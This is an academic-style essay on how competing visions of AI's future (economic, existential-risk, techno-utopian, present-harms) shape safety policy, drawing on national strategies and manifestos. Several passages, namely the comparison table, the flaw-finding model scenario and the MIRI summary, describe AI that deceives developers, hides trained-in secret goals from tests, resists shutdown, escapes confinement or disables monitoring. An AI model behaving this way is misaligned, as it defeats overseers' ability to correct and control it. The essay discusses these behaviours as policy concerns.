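# Competing public visions of AI's future and their effect on safety policy

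## What a sociotechnical imaginary is, and the three visions compared

AI safety policy consists of the laws, budgets, tests and company rules meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. Which harms people try to prevent depends partly on what they expect AI to become. Since the early 2020s, three pictures of that future have competed for the attention of governments, companies and donors. Many ministers and business leaders describe AI as a new source of growth and national strength, and worry most about falling behind. Some researchers and campaigners warn that it could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Several heads of AI companies, and some of their investors, promise abundance and the defeat of disease, and see delay as the main danger. A fourth group, strong in universities and civil-rights organisations, rejects all three pictures because they obscure harm that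 AI systems already do, such as biased decisions and mass surveillance.

Academic work on such pictures draws heavily on a concept from science and technology studies, the field that examines how science and society shape each other. Sheila Jasanoff, a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, and her collaborator Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the "sociotechnical imaginary" in 2009. It is roughly a shared vision of a desirable future that people hope to reach through science and technology, and that they perform in public and build into institutions. According to the theory, such a vision tends to shape what the people who share it fund, regulate and fear. It is hard to test whether this is true of AI safety, because companies and politicians have many other reasons for what they do.

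### The definition, part by part

Jasanoff and Kim at first wrote about the imaginaries of nations. In 2015, Jasanoff widened the concept to include companies, social movements and professional societies, according to *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 articles that use it. She redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". She adds that these visions draw on shared ideas of a social order that advances in science and technology would make possible, and that would encourage further advances.

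Sociotechnical imaginaries are collectively held. According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, an individual's persuasive vision becomes an imaginary only if it takes hold in other minds and people start working to make it real. A South Korean scandal of the mid-2000s shows how firmly a public can hold one. After the celebrated biologist Hwang Woo-suk was exposed for fabricating results on cloned human embryos, nearly 70 percent of South Koreans in a poll still wanted to give his team a second chance if it had the technology to produce such embryos. Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling, in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, argue that people judged the fraud through their hopes for a future in which "Korean" technology secured the nation's economy, rather than simply ignoring it.

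Institutional stability means that the vision has become part of ministries, budgets, statutes and training courses that outlast its first supporters. CASTAC's *Anthropology, STS, and the Politics of Imagination in Navigating Socio-Environmental Change* (2024) describes an old example, the Dutch defence against the sea. Centuries of dikes, pumps and sluices, and of public bodies to run them, gave the Dutch great faith in engineering, which drew more people and property onto drained land. The land is still sinking, so the defences have to grow. This is an example of lock-in, in which the money and institutions committed to a vision make it harder to abandon.

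People in authority perform a vision when they act it out before an audience, in speeches, demonstrations, laws or court rulings. One example, included in the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Resources*, is President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" address to the United Nations, in which he contrasted peaceful nuclear power with the memory of Hiroshima. The speaker's position matters as much as the words. Barkett (2026) points out in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, a study of AI companies, that an anonymous blogger's prediction about AI carries none of the weight of the same prediction from the head of the firm building the system.

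Finally, "desirable" means desirable to the people who hold the vision, not necessarily to those who study it. *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2015), for example, includes a chapter on Cecil Rhodes's plans for South Africa.

### Nuclear power in two countries

Jasanoff and Kim (2009) first applied the concept to civilian nuclear power, in *Containing the Atom*. The United States and South Korea relied on the same physics and some of the same hardware, since South Korea bought reactors from the American firm Westinghouse, but their visions differed. American officials presented the state as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control and needed "containment". In South Korea the dominant vision was "atoms for development". President Park Chung Hee put the underlying idea into the constitution in 1972, with an article that called for promoting science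 and technology for the sake of the national economy.

The two states also provided very differently for an accident. *Containing the Atom* records that South Korean law in 1975 capped liability at 3 billion won, then about $6.2 million. By 2001 the cap had risen to 50 billion won, a little under $40 million at that year's exchange rate. The corresponding American total was about $10 billion.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Much of the argument that followed, before regulators and in the courts, was about which risks the state had to contain. A residents' group wanted the federal regulator to consider the psychological harm of restarting the undamaged reactor on the same site. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the regulator did not have to, which left fear of another accident outside the official meaning of safety, while radiation remained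 within it.

South Korean newspapers wrote about the safety of the country's reactors within days of the accident, but the state kept building more. When the safety of two further reactors became a public issue in 1988, the science ministry tried to calm the public by inviting experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency to carry out an independent preliminary analysis. In 1992, after a dispute over nuclear facilities on Anmyŏn Island, another ministry set up an organisation to reassure people about nuclear safety. When the goal is development, officials easily come to see public doubt as another obstacle.

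The comparison fits the theory but can't prove it, because the two countries differ in too many other ways. South Korea in 1975 was far poorer than the United States and had an authoritarian government, and either difference could explain a low liability cap without a national vision. Jasanoff and Kim themselves call imaginaries "never strictly determinative of policy outcomes" in a later article, quoted in Bacchi's (2022) *Sociotechnical imaginaries and WPR exploring connections*. According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Methodological Pointers*, interpretive comparison of this kind does not necessarily aim to find causal connections that hold across cases. It is good at revealing assumptions that people inside one country no longer notice, but showing that a vision changed a policy requires other evidence as well.

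### Frames, forecasts, ideologies and promises

Sociotechnical imaginaries are related to frames and policy agendas. A frame presents an issue in a way that stresses some of its features and so suggests what the problem and the remedy are. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a lawyer can frame the case as a faulty product, which points towards damages, or as unlicensed medicine, which points towards a licence. A policy agenda is the set of problems that decision-makers are giving serious attention at a given time. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes imaginaries as less explicit than frames or agendas and less tied to a single issue or goal. An imaginary can therefore influence how someone frames many issues. For example, an official who sees AI as a contest between nations will tend to frame chip exports,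 visas and copyright as questions of competitiveness.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and events can refute it. An economist may forecast mass unemployment from AI without wanting it or proposing a response. Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling describe imaginaries, by contrast, as accounts of both attainable futures and futures people ought to attain.

Ideology covers more than technology, including who should hold power, own property and pay tax. A free-marketeer and a state planner disagree about nearly all of that, but both may expect AI to make their country rich. Two members of the same party may also disagree about whether AI could end humanity. These distinctions are not sharp.

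How far a vision has spread matters more for AI. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner, writing about synthetic biology in 2015, used the term "vanguard vision" for a future that a small leading group puts forward before a wider public shares it. Many such visions stall. Hendriks and colleagues describe a Swedish case in which plans to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere won over technical experts and some policymakers but never resonated much with wider society. Barkett applies Hilgartner's term to the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, whose authority to describe the future comes from being closest to the technology.

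Much of the best-known writing on AI's future is of this vanguard kind, consisting of essays and manifestos by a few people. A manifesto is evidence that somebody holds a vision, but it takes budgets, offices and laws to show that a government does. "Vision" is therefore the safer word for the rival futures of AI, and "imaginary" fits only where one of them has become established in institutions.

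The sociology of expectations studies something narrower, the specific promises people make about a technology to attract attention, justify investment and line up partners. Hendriks and colleagues illustrate the difference with "Industry 4.0", a German label for networked factories. Trade associations told their member firms how it would benefit them, for instance through smoother production, and these promises sat within a larger picture of Germany's future as an industrial nation. Promises can help fulfil themselves by drawing in money, talent and legitimacy, which make success more likely. Warnings may work in a similar way. A credible prediction that AI models will help people build weapons can attract funding for tests of that ability. Such tests could find a real danger early, but they could also make it look more pressing than dangers that nobody has paid to measure.

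### Can extinction be an imaginary?

The definition covers only desirable futures. Taken strictly, it would exclude visions of human extinction, and so leave out the people who have done most to make AI look dangerous. Jasanoff had a reason for this restriction. Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff*, a chapter from a master's thesis on her work, explains that she sees efforts to build new technological futures as rooted in positive hopes of social progress, accompanied by fear.

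Jasanoff's concept also leaves room for feared futures. CASTAC quotes a looser wording from the same 2015 essay, in which imaginaries are visions of desirable futures "or of resistance against the undesirable". Her book with Kim has a chapter on Austria called "Keeping Technologies Out". Austrians voted in 1978 not to switch on a finished nuclear power station, and a refusal of that kind can become part of how a country sees itself. American "containment" also centred on a feared future. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society finds "negative imaginaries" of crisis, failure and falling behind throughout Western science policy, from the Cold War to a 2007 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on America's lagging competitiveness. This evidence suggests that the economic vision of AI relies on a feared future almost as much as the existential one does.

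The existential-risk vision also includes a good future, though in little detail. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare manifestos from rival camps in *The Stories We Govern By* and find that those who fear extinction put safety and survival first and allow for a better future once these are secure. This camp also describes how humanity would get there, through coordinated international control, strict limits on development or a halt to it, and a working "off switch". These arrangements amount to a social order that people can build institutions around.

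If every widely shared fear counted as an imaginary, the term would be too broad to be useful, so it seems reasonable to require that the fear come with some account of how society should organise itself in response. People who share a fear also have less to agree on than people who share a hope. Of two people who both expect uncontrolled AI to end in catastrophe, one may want a worldwide halt while the other wants a careful company to build advanced AI before a careless one does. The existential-risk vision is therefore unlikely to lead to the same policy everywhere.

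### The three visions and their critics

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three camps: those who warn of existential risk, "accelerationists" who want unrestricted AI development, and critical scholars of present harms. They do not treat the economic vision as a separate camp, but they summarise an earlier study of national AI strategies by Bareis and Katzenbach, in which governments present AI as inevitable and call for leadership. The economic vision deserves its own row in the table because a finance minister who wants a larger share of the world's AI industry is thinking about the country's rank, while an entrepreneur who wants to end scarcity is thinking about humanity as a whole and may not care which country achieves it. The last column of the table is partly an inference from the other three.

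| | The good future | The main danger | Who should act | Safety problems that follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic-revolution vision | Growth, higher productivity, national strength | Falling behind other countries | Governments as investors and promoters, together with industry | Unreliable products, low public trust, theft of technology, dependence on foreign suppliers |
| Existential-risk vision | Humanity survives and stays in control | AI without adequate control kills or permanently disempowers humanity | Governments acting together, with technical experts | Models that deceive their developers or resist shutdown; abilities that could cause mass death |
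| Techno-utopian vision | Abundance, the defeat of disease, a transformed human condition | Delay, through fear or regulation | Founders, engineers and companies, with little interference | Faults that would hold back the benefits; the cost of cures and inventions that arrive late |
| Present-harms critique | Technology that answers to the communities it affects, who may refuse it | Bias, surveillance and exploitation that are already happening | Affected communities, workers and regulators | Discrimination, wrongful decisions without appeal, intrusive monitoring, bad working conditions |

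Hardly anyone fits only one row. Barkett notes that the two chief executives concede real risks but fold them into an optimistic story, which places them mainly in the techno-utopian row and partly in the one above. Those who hope for abundance and those who fear extinction both assume that AI will soon be powerful enough to remake the world. Defenders of the present-harms critique tend to reject that premise, which leads to the diversion charge, the claim that talk of future catastrophe draws attention, money or rules away from present harms.

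Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three camps they describe treat AI's course as more or less fixed, and so narrow the range of policies that anyone will consider. This objection is strongest against the accelerationists. It is weaker against the other two camps, even on the evidence Oldenburg and Papyshev present, because the existential-risk manifesto calls for governments to halt or strictly limit development, and the present-harms manifesto treats AI as something communities can reshape or reject.

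### One model, four problems

Suppose a company trains a model that can read the code of a widely used operating system, find flaws that no programmer has noticed, and write a program to exploit each one. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about what the safety problem is.

An official who holds the economic vision worries that a rival country will get such a model first or steal this one. The official will want to know how well the company protects its systems and how soon domestic banks and software firms can use the model to fix their own code, and would see a rule that delays those fixes as a risk in itself.

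Someone who fears loss of human control will look at the model's behaviour. A system that can break into other computers might also escape the one that confines it, copy itself elsewhere or switch off its monitoring. The natural response is to test for these behaviours in a sealed environment before release, and to decide in advance which results would mean training must stop.

The techno-utopian expects the model to end insecure software and wants defenders to get it quickly, because every month the company holds it back, hospitals keep running code that criminals can break. Critics of present harms will ask who will use the model, and on whom. Police forces and spyware firms already buy software flaws to get into the phones of journalists and activists. A cheap supply of these flaws would make that easier, and a small clinic with no technical staff would be the last to install the fixes.

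All four might still support the same measure. If the company gives early access only to people who maintain important software, the official gets quicker repairs at home, the person worried about control gets a slower release, the optimist gets help for defenders, and the critic gets a limit on spyware firms. So it is seldom possible to tell from a policy alone which vision is behind it. Officials' requests to the company are better evidence, because a report on patching times, a test of whether the model can escape a sealed environment, and a register of buyers each address a different worry.

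### When a danger counts

To find out whether a vision has changed policy, one needs some way of telling that an institution takes a danger seriously. Speeches are a poor guide, since a minister can deplore ten dangers in a morning. A danger is a legitimate safety problem, in the sense that matters for policy, when an institution does at least one of four things that outsiders can check:

- It names the danger in its mandate, for example in the founding document of an agency.
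- It spends money or assigns staff to it.
- It demands evidence about it, such as test results before a model's release.
- It attaches a legal duty to it, so that somebody who neglects the danger can face a fine, a lawsuit or a ban.

In the case of the flaw-finding model, an agency might have "cyber security" in its mandate for years and employ nobody who can test a model. A company might run expensive tests that no law requires. Because one sign can be present without the others, it helps to record which ones are. Money and legal duties are usually harder commitments to make than a mandate, which is easy to write and rewrite, so they are better evidence that an institution is serious. After 1983, the American nuclear regulator had a duty concerning radiation but none concerning residents' dread of another accident, though both came from the same reactors.

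"Legitimate" here describes a danger's standing inside an institution. A real danger can have none of the four signs, and a danger with all four may turn out to be minor. The signs also don't measure success, because a well-funded test may be a bad one.

### Rival explanations

Even where a vision spreads and the four signs follow, something else may have produced them, most obviously commercial interest. Barkett fairly presents the sceptic's case that talk of inevitability keeps a company's valuation high and talk of humanity's welfare helps to manage the risk of regulation. Warnings of catastrophe can also be profitable, since they advertise the product's power and may bring in rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Barkett replies that executives who write about the future of civilisation are also shaping their own idea of their interests. That may be right, but it makes the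 two explanations impossible to separate by reading essays. The useful cases are those in which vision and profit favour different actions, as when a company delays a lucrative release over a danger that no customer or regulator has asked about.

New AI capabilities, rather than visions of AI's future, could also explain a safety policy. Officials may start to worry about software flaws simply because a model has begun to find them. Political scientists can test such rival explanations through process tracing, which means reconstructing the sequence of events and documents behind a decision. If an agency set up its tests well before any model had the ability in question, the ability cannot have prompted them, although a forecast of it may have. Comparing countries also helps, because the same frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, reach many capitals within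 days of each other. Where responses differ, capability alone cannot be the reason. Often both explanations will apply, as they may have after Three Mile Island, when the same accident drew different responses in Washington and Seoul.

Changes of government also make it harder to tell whether a vision of AI has shaped policy. A new administration brings new staff, new donors and a wish to undo what its predecessor did, and it may adopt a vision of AI mainly to describe changes it wanted for those reasons. If an AI safety office gets a new name but keeps running the same tests, the new vision has mostly changed the wording. If policy changes while the same party stays in power, the election cannot explain the shift.

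Existing legal traditions are the rival explanation for policy that is easiest to overlook. Oldenburg and Papyshev credit the present-harms critique with informing the European Union's AI Act. But the Act also takes much of its structure from older European product safety law, which obliges makers of machines, toys and medical devices to meet certain requirements before they sell, and lawmakers might have written something similar without AI's critics. The theory of imaginaries makes the two explanations harder to separate, because it treats an old body of law as the product of an earlier vision, in this case a single market in safe goods. Researchers can still check whether a given danger appears in the new law but not in the old, and who put it there.

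## What governments' AI strategies promise and fear

A national AI strategy is a government document that usually combines a picture of the future with AI, a list of goals, and measures to reach them, such as research grants or training courses. Canada and China published early examples in 2017, and more than 60 countries had a strategy by 2025, according to *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025). Nearly all of them include the economic-revolution vision. This may be partly because economic ministries wrote some of them, as in Denmark (the finance and business ministries) and Finland (the ministry of economic affairs).

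### One story in four countries

*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) compares the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, and much later research builds on it. It covers documents that sitting governments officially published as AI strategy between 2016 and 2020 and that contained at least some policy measures, plus an American text from 2021, after the change of president. The fourteen documents vary widely in kind. China's are two government plans and a white paper on technical standards. The American ones include two Pentagon strategies and the summary of a White House meeting with industry, and the French ones include a speech by President Emmanuel Macron.

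Bareis and Katzenbach first read all the texts without regard to country and noted recurring themes. They then grouped the themes and worked out how these fitted together into one argument, which was much the same in all four countries. The argument begins by presenting AI as a force that is already on its way. China's 2017 plan says AI will "profoundly change human society and life", and Macron told his audience that the revolution "is happening today". Competition then makes adoption look necessary. Germany's high-tech strategy states that "the fast beat the slow", and the Pentagon warned that failing to adopt AI would weaken alliances and lower American living standards. Finally, governments admit that nobody knows how the change will turn out, which gives national leaders a reason to step in.

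Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this ending seems to contradict the beginning, since it is hard to see what a leader can still decide about an unstoppable force. The contradiction is smaller than they suggest, because a government can believe that other countries will develop AI whatever it does and still choose where to use it at home. But they are right that the story leaves out the question of whether a given office or hospital should use AI at all. A reader who accepts the story will discuss how to adopt AI and may never ask that question.

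The four governments wanted different things from AI. The German government wrote about manufacturing, under the label "AI made in Germany", and about self-determination for every citizen. Macron spoke of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology becomes a means of control, and his government gave priority to medicine and clean transport on its AI web page. The Trump administration promised to empower American workers by removing barriers to innovation "wherever and whenever we can". In the Chinese plan, AI would detect changes in public mood in time for the authorities to respond, and so play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable.

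Some of this contrast probably comes from the choice of documents, because a president lecturing at the Collège de France will sound more philosophical than officials summarizing a meeting with companies. But a free market and automated social management are too different for that to explain all of it.

### How a promise could become hard to abandon

Bareis and Katzenbach also argue that these texts help to bring about the futures they describe. Their argument leads from words to lock-in in roughly five steps:

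1. A government declares that AI is coming anyway and that this is the moment to act.
2. It picks a national path, such as ethical AI for German industry, and commits research money, principles and regulation to it.
3. The commitments turn the vision into projects, infrastructure and organisations.
4. Companies and citizens now expect results, so politicians who made the promise come under pressure to deliver, with their reputations at stake.
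5. Leaving the path becomes costly, and other ways of using AI, or of doing without it, get less attention.

Older work in the sociology of expectations describes how an option becomes a promise and the promise becomes a requirement that engineers have to meet. Governments' AI strategies are good evidence for the start of this sequence. In the interview *I miss imaginaries that spell out ideas of AI* (Nova, 2019), Katzenbach cites Macron's plan to spend €1.5 billion on AI during his presidency. For the later steps, he and Bareis rely on the older work. They say only that lock-in "might" follow, since governments fall and projects run into lawsuits.

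The American evidence for lock-in is mixed. The Trump administration took a substantially different approach to AI after the 2016 election, so its predecessor's commitments evidently did not bind it tightly. Yet the Biden administration kept the goal of American leadership and, like its predecessor, tied the country's prosperity to being ahead in technology. The goal of leading may lock in more easily than any particular way of reaching it. Testing this would require finding a government that tried to leave its chosen path and seeing what stopped it.

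### Hope and fear on the same page

In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) studied the emotions that go with this story. They use "entrainment" to mean the way a text can draw readers into a shared feeling about what AI ought to be. They read 22 strategies (1,068 pages) from 21 European countries, published between September 2017 and February 2020. They also interviewed three policy advisers, and one of the researchers took part in three national drafting committees over six months.

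By one account, national AI strategies attach values such as fairness to AI and then make it feel familiar, even patriotic. The Czech strategy credited a Czech writer, Karel Čapek, with coining the word "robot". The strategies create most of their urgency by putting a fear next to a hope. Belgium's strategy said that AI "can set us free" and soon afterwards that "we are at risk of falling behind". Finland's warned of large-scale unemployment, while Germany's predicted that drivers would soon no longer have to hunt for a parking space.

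Bucher and her colleagues group fears of harm with fears of national decline, but the two can call for opposite remedies. Belgium's strategy also mentions recruiting software that favours men for technical jobs. The obvious response is to test the software and perhaps withdraw it, whereas the response to falling behind is to hurry. When both fears appear in a general call to act now, a ministry can more easily respond by investing than by justifying a delay.

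To check their reading, Bucher and colleagues used software to score each sentence in the texts as positive, negative or neutral. Most sentences were neutral or positive, with a smaller negative share in most documents. Warnings came near the beginning of Iceland's strategy and recurred throughout Belgium's and Austria's, while Germany's emotional language came late. These results are only suggestive, because a dictionary of emotional words can't distinguish a sentence that raises alarm about cyber threats from one that merely lists them as a topic.

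The interviews are more revealing, though there are only three. One adviser said the aim had been to create "a political mandate for action", and also complained of "hysteria" about AI in the media, which the strategy was meant to calm. Another recalled a country whose president had imposed the rhetoric, and described strategies that grew out of a fear of missing the fourth industrial revolution or a wish to become a regional hub. So at least some drafters deliberately chose the emotional tone of their strategies. Bucher and colleagues say they did not trace its effects on behaviour.

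Many European strategies may also sound alike because, in December 2018, the European Commission called on every member state to have one in place by mid-2019. Governments were writing at about the same time and could borrow from those that had finished first. Bucher and colleagues add that familiar phrases are safe, since opponents find it harder to attack a minister for writing what every other country has written. The repeated talk of races and revolutions may therefore be weaker evidence of what each government believed than it seems.

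### Democracy, data and hospitals

Several democratic governments also wrote about what AI could do for democracy itself. Paltieli's *The political imaginary of National AI Strategies* argues that these strategies present AI as a way for democracies to overcome some of their difficulties, and so help citizens imagine a future "AI democracy". In this future, people are autonomous and have rights over their data, but the government also expects them to share it for the common good. Autonomous people may refuse. If many do, the planned public services lack the data they need, and officials can come to see privacy as a matter of persuading people to take part.

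Most governments with AI strategies did not consult citizens about them. In *Missing Persons*, Aaronson and Zable examined 68 countries and the European Union and found that 43 of them had an AI strategy by October 2022. Only 18 had tried to involve citizens in writing it. Thirteen of those openly invited comments, and four gave evidence that the comments had helped shape the final text. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on national control over AI, adds that ethical language in a strategy is not evidence that the people affected can influence decisions.

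These expectations are most concrete in health care. In *The future vision(s) of AI health in the Nordics*, Tucker (2023) searched the Danish, Finnish, Norwegian and Swedish strategies for passages on health and sorted them by theme. All four governments treated the spread of AI in medicine as inevitable and expected private companies to lead it. The Finnish strategy recommended that the public health service offer programs that propose diagnoses "because other actors will make such applications in any case". All four strategies justified AI in health care mainly by its efficiency. Their shared vision did not include more equal health, which is surprising in countries known for their welfare states.

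The strategies contain safeguards. Danish doctors would always make the final diagnosis, and the Finnish strategy preferred to pair a doctor with an AI system, which it called a "centaur". But privacy law appears partly as an obstacle. According to the Finnish strategy, too strict a reading of the EU's data protection regulation could endanger other people's right to health care. Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, listed the same regulation among the things that hold companies back.

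Tucker uses these passages to extend the lock-in argument. The Nordic states have strong leverage because they can write the rules and they control some very good national health registers. Because they have promised efficient care through private innovation, they come under pressure to loosen the rules and open the registers, and each concession leaves them with less influence over what follows. This is plausible, but a state can open a register without losing control of it. Norway planned a national platform through which researchers would use health data, and a state that runs the platform can still set conditions for access.

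### Counting goals and grouping countries

Close reading brings out how an argument works, but not how common it is. Azin and Zandhessami therefore had two coders look for twelve kinds of objective in national strategies. They describe their sample as "15-20" strategies and list 20 countries. Besides environmental sustainability, they coded the following eleven objectives:

| Objective | Share of strategies |
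|---|---|
| Economic competitiveness | 95% |
| Scientific leadership | 90% |
| Ethical or responsible AI | 85% |
| Digitalisation of industry | 75% |
| Transformation of the public sector | 70% |
| Workforce development | 65% |
| International collaboration | 65% |
| Regulatory framework | 60% |
| Social welfare | 55% |
| Data systems | 50% |
| National security | 45% |

Ethics ranks almost as high as growth in these figures, but many governments named ethical AI and then wrote little about how to achieve it. The coders also rated how fully each objective was worked out, for example whether the government had attached money and specific measures to it. Competitiveness and science were the most detailed. Research funding appeared in 95 percent of the strategies.

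Azin and Zandhessami also report that governments moved from a narrow economic focus in 2017 and 2018 to more balanced goals between 2021 and 2025. The evidence for that last period is thin, because it rests on three documents from Brazil, Australia and Britain, all dated 2021.

A newer comparison covers 56 countries and uses the latest strategy from each. Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, scored every text on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They then grouped countries with similar profiles, and arrived at four archetypes:

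- A growth-oriented group, with more weight on climate and data, includes the United States, Britain, Denmark, Sweden, Brazil and Bangladesh.
- A balanced group that leans towards ethics and regulation includes France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia.
- A balanced group that leans towards the economy and public services includes China, India, Japan, Singapore and Estonia.
- A small group whose strategies engage only lightly with any of the themes includes Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi and the United Arab Emirates.

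These groups do not follow the usual division into American, European and Chinese models. Each archetype describes a document rather than a national character, so a country's place depends heavily on the researchers' categories and the document they pick. Azin and Zandhessami count Denmark and Sweden among "rights-based" countries, based on strategies from 2018 and 2019, while Antoine and Chalmers put both in the same group as the United States. For the United States, Antoine and Chalmers used the government's AI Action Plan of 2025. They write that its legislative recommendations of March 2026, a shorter text with a narrower purpose, would put the country elsewhere on their map, but they give no score for that text.

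### What becomes of "safety"

Safety is missing from both Azin and Zandhessami's twelve objectives and Antoine and Chalmers's eight themes. That proves little, because coders without a category for safety could not have recorded it as such, and could have placed dangers under "ethics", "regulation" or "national security". The wording of the strategies is better evidence, and several of them treat safety as important largely because it affects something else.

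Governments often treat safety as a way to win trust, and through trust, adoption. According to the Finnish strategy, makers of medical equipment must ensure that new technology "will earn the trust of both professionals and patients". The Danish government required that AI in health care not undermine the confidence of citizens and staff. An unreliable product is then dangerous partly because it could put people off AI altogether. This argument can lead to real protection, such as the Danish rule about diagnoses. But it gives officials little reason to look for dangers the public hasn't noticed, and a publicity campaign that restores trust may cost less than a better product. Some governments go further. Sweden's wrote that ethical, safety and security considerations "cannot be an afterthought" in the design of AI, which means engineers should address them whether or not anyone is worried.

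Other governments fear dependence on foreign suppliers. Tran observes that governments increasingly point to home-grown models, public computing centres and locally hosted cloud services as signs of sovereignty. The worry is reasonable, since an export ban or a contract dispute could cut off a service a country relies on. But domestic suppliers can also sell biased or badly tested systems. Tran cites a 2024 study by Mügge, who found that European debate about AI sovereignty gave more weight to independence and competitiveness than to citizens' control over their own lives.

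The Chinese plan uses "public safety" to mean something AI would provide, through a system of "intelligent monitoring and early warning and control". A critic of AI's present harms would call the same system a danger.

African governments depend heavily on foreign AI suppliers but express relatively little concern about them. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read the strategies of thirteen African countries and the African Union, together with 35 speeches and statements from 2023 to 2026. They rated the emphasis on development as high in all fourteen strategies, while attention to safety ranged from high in Nigeria and Morocco to low in six countries, including Egypt and Senegal. The risks officials discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybercrime and lost jobs. Kenya's strategy mentions "data colonialism" and the power of platforms, but technological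 dependence received little attention overall. Governments that need foreign companies to supply the technology may be reluctant to describe them as a threat.

Iluobe and Selvan also looked for mentions of dangers from increasingly capable frontier models, including systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare, and again found very little. Because they searched for these dangers, their result is stronger evidence that the strategies rarely discuss them than the lack of such a category in another study's coding scheme. Most of the European strategies in the other studies date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when few governments anywhere were discussing such risks, so their omission of the subject is less significant.

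### From the text to a decision

A strategy often comes after some of the decisions it appears to announce. Tucker reads the Danish government's "signature projects" for AI in hospitals as a justification for both past and future spending. Katzenbach told Nova that most strategies list existing policies, and that they do much more to guide and legitimize later measures than to start any. In 2019 he thought their effect on policy was "hard to evaluate for now". Two years later he and Bareis wrote more confidently that strategies help bring about the futures they describe, but they had read documents and had not followed any project through to a finished system.

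It is just as hard to tell from a strategy's text whether the government carried it out. Naming a danger and promising money to address it are weak signs that a government takes it seriously, but only budgets and staff lists show whether the money arrived. Comparing a strategy with leaders' speeches provides a weaker check. Iluobe and Selvan rated attention to safety as medium to high in Ethiopia's strategy but low in its leaders' public statements, and found smaller gaps of the same kind in Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda. Specialist drafters or foreign advisers may supply a strategy's paragraphs on risk, while a prime minister speaks to voters and investors. The comparison doesn't show whether ministries follow the strategy or the speeches.

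## How manifestos and chief executives' essays picture AI's future

Manifestos, open letters and personal essays are among the best sources for the existential-risk and techno-utopian visions, because someone writing one can describe a future without the compromises that a national strategy needs to satisfy several ministries.

### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared rival camps by choosing one text from each. *The Problem*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California put on its website in February 2025, represents those who warn of existential risk. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), by a prominent technology investor, represents the accelerationists. The third text is a research philosophy that the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published in 2022. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and critic of the large AI companies,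 founded DAIR to do research with the people technology affects.

Oldenburg and Papyshev put the same questions to each text under four headings, and read them roughly as follows:

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Extinction by default; a better future only once survival is secure | Endless growth and abundance | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
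| Social order and values | Everyone may lose; AI researchers do not take the danger seriously enough | Entrepreneurs and markets bring progress; regulators and sceptics obstruct it | Communities lead research and share its rewards |
| Role of science and technology | May pass out of human hands | Solves every material problem | Political, and should follow a community's needs |
| Human agency | A short time left for governments to act together | Lies with builders and free markets | Lies with grass-roots movements |

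MIRI argues that AI is unlikely to stop at human ability, because computers have often overtaken people soon after matching them, as in the game of Go. It adds that companies want AI that can complete long and difficult tasks, and that a system must keep working towards a goal despite obstacles to do this well. But engineers train neural networks rather than design them, and have no reliable way to give one the goal they intend. If a very capable system had some other goal, an attempt to correct it or switch it off would be another obstacle to that goal. MIRI concludes that nobody should build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every ability, until scientists agree that it would not destroy humanity.

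Much depends on whether training fails to instil the right goals. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers at Anthropic trained a model to follow secret instructions, which stayed hidden during later tests. This is evidence that tests can miss a hidden goal, but weaker evidence that such goals arise by themselves, because the researchers had put the instructions there.

Andreessen argues that technology is the only source of growth that never runs out, and that markets spread its benefits. He expects AI to prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and so writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls failing to build an AI that would have saved people "a form of murder". He does not weigh these deaths against any that a hasty release might cause. He also describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, conducted under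 names that include "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". In his vision, the work of both MIRI and DAIR is therefore part of the danger.

Andreessen insists that "we are not Utopians", because he takes people as they are and expects change to come step by step. A *Fortune* article is titled *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023). The title seems fair, since he also hopes to make physical goods as cheap as pencils and to see a population of 50 billion or more.

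DAIR's philosophy is an odd counterpart to these two because it is mainly about how to do research. An illustrated version of it, *Towards truly community-centered research*, consists largely of questions for researchers, such as who benefits from a study and how they pay participants. It asks readers to imagine other technological futures but does not describe one in detail.

### Is the future fixed?

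Oldenburg and Papyshev use these texts as evidence for their claim that belief in a fixed path narrows the choice of policies. Each text presents AI's future as largely settled unless people adopt the remedy it proposes. MIRI proposes a worldwide halt, Andreessen proposes free markets, and DAIR proposes a transfer of power to communities.

MIRI's leaders are not fatalists, because their warning is conditional. They put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively and soon, but they devote a section to how a response could avert it. Andreessen quotes the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is "open, not predetermined". He also complains that precaution stopped the spread of nuclear power, so he evidently believes that a society can turn a technology down. His image of a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward forever fits the charge of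 determinism better.

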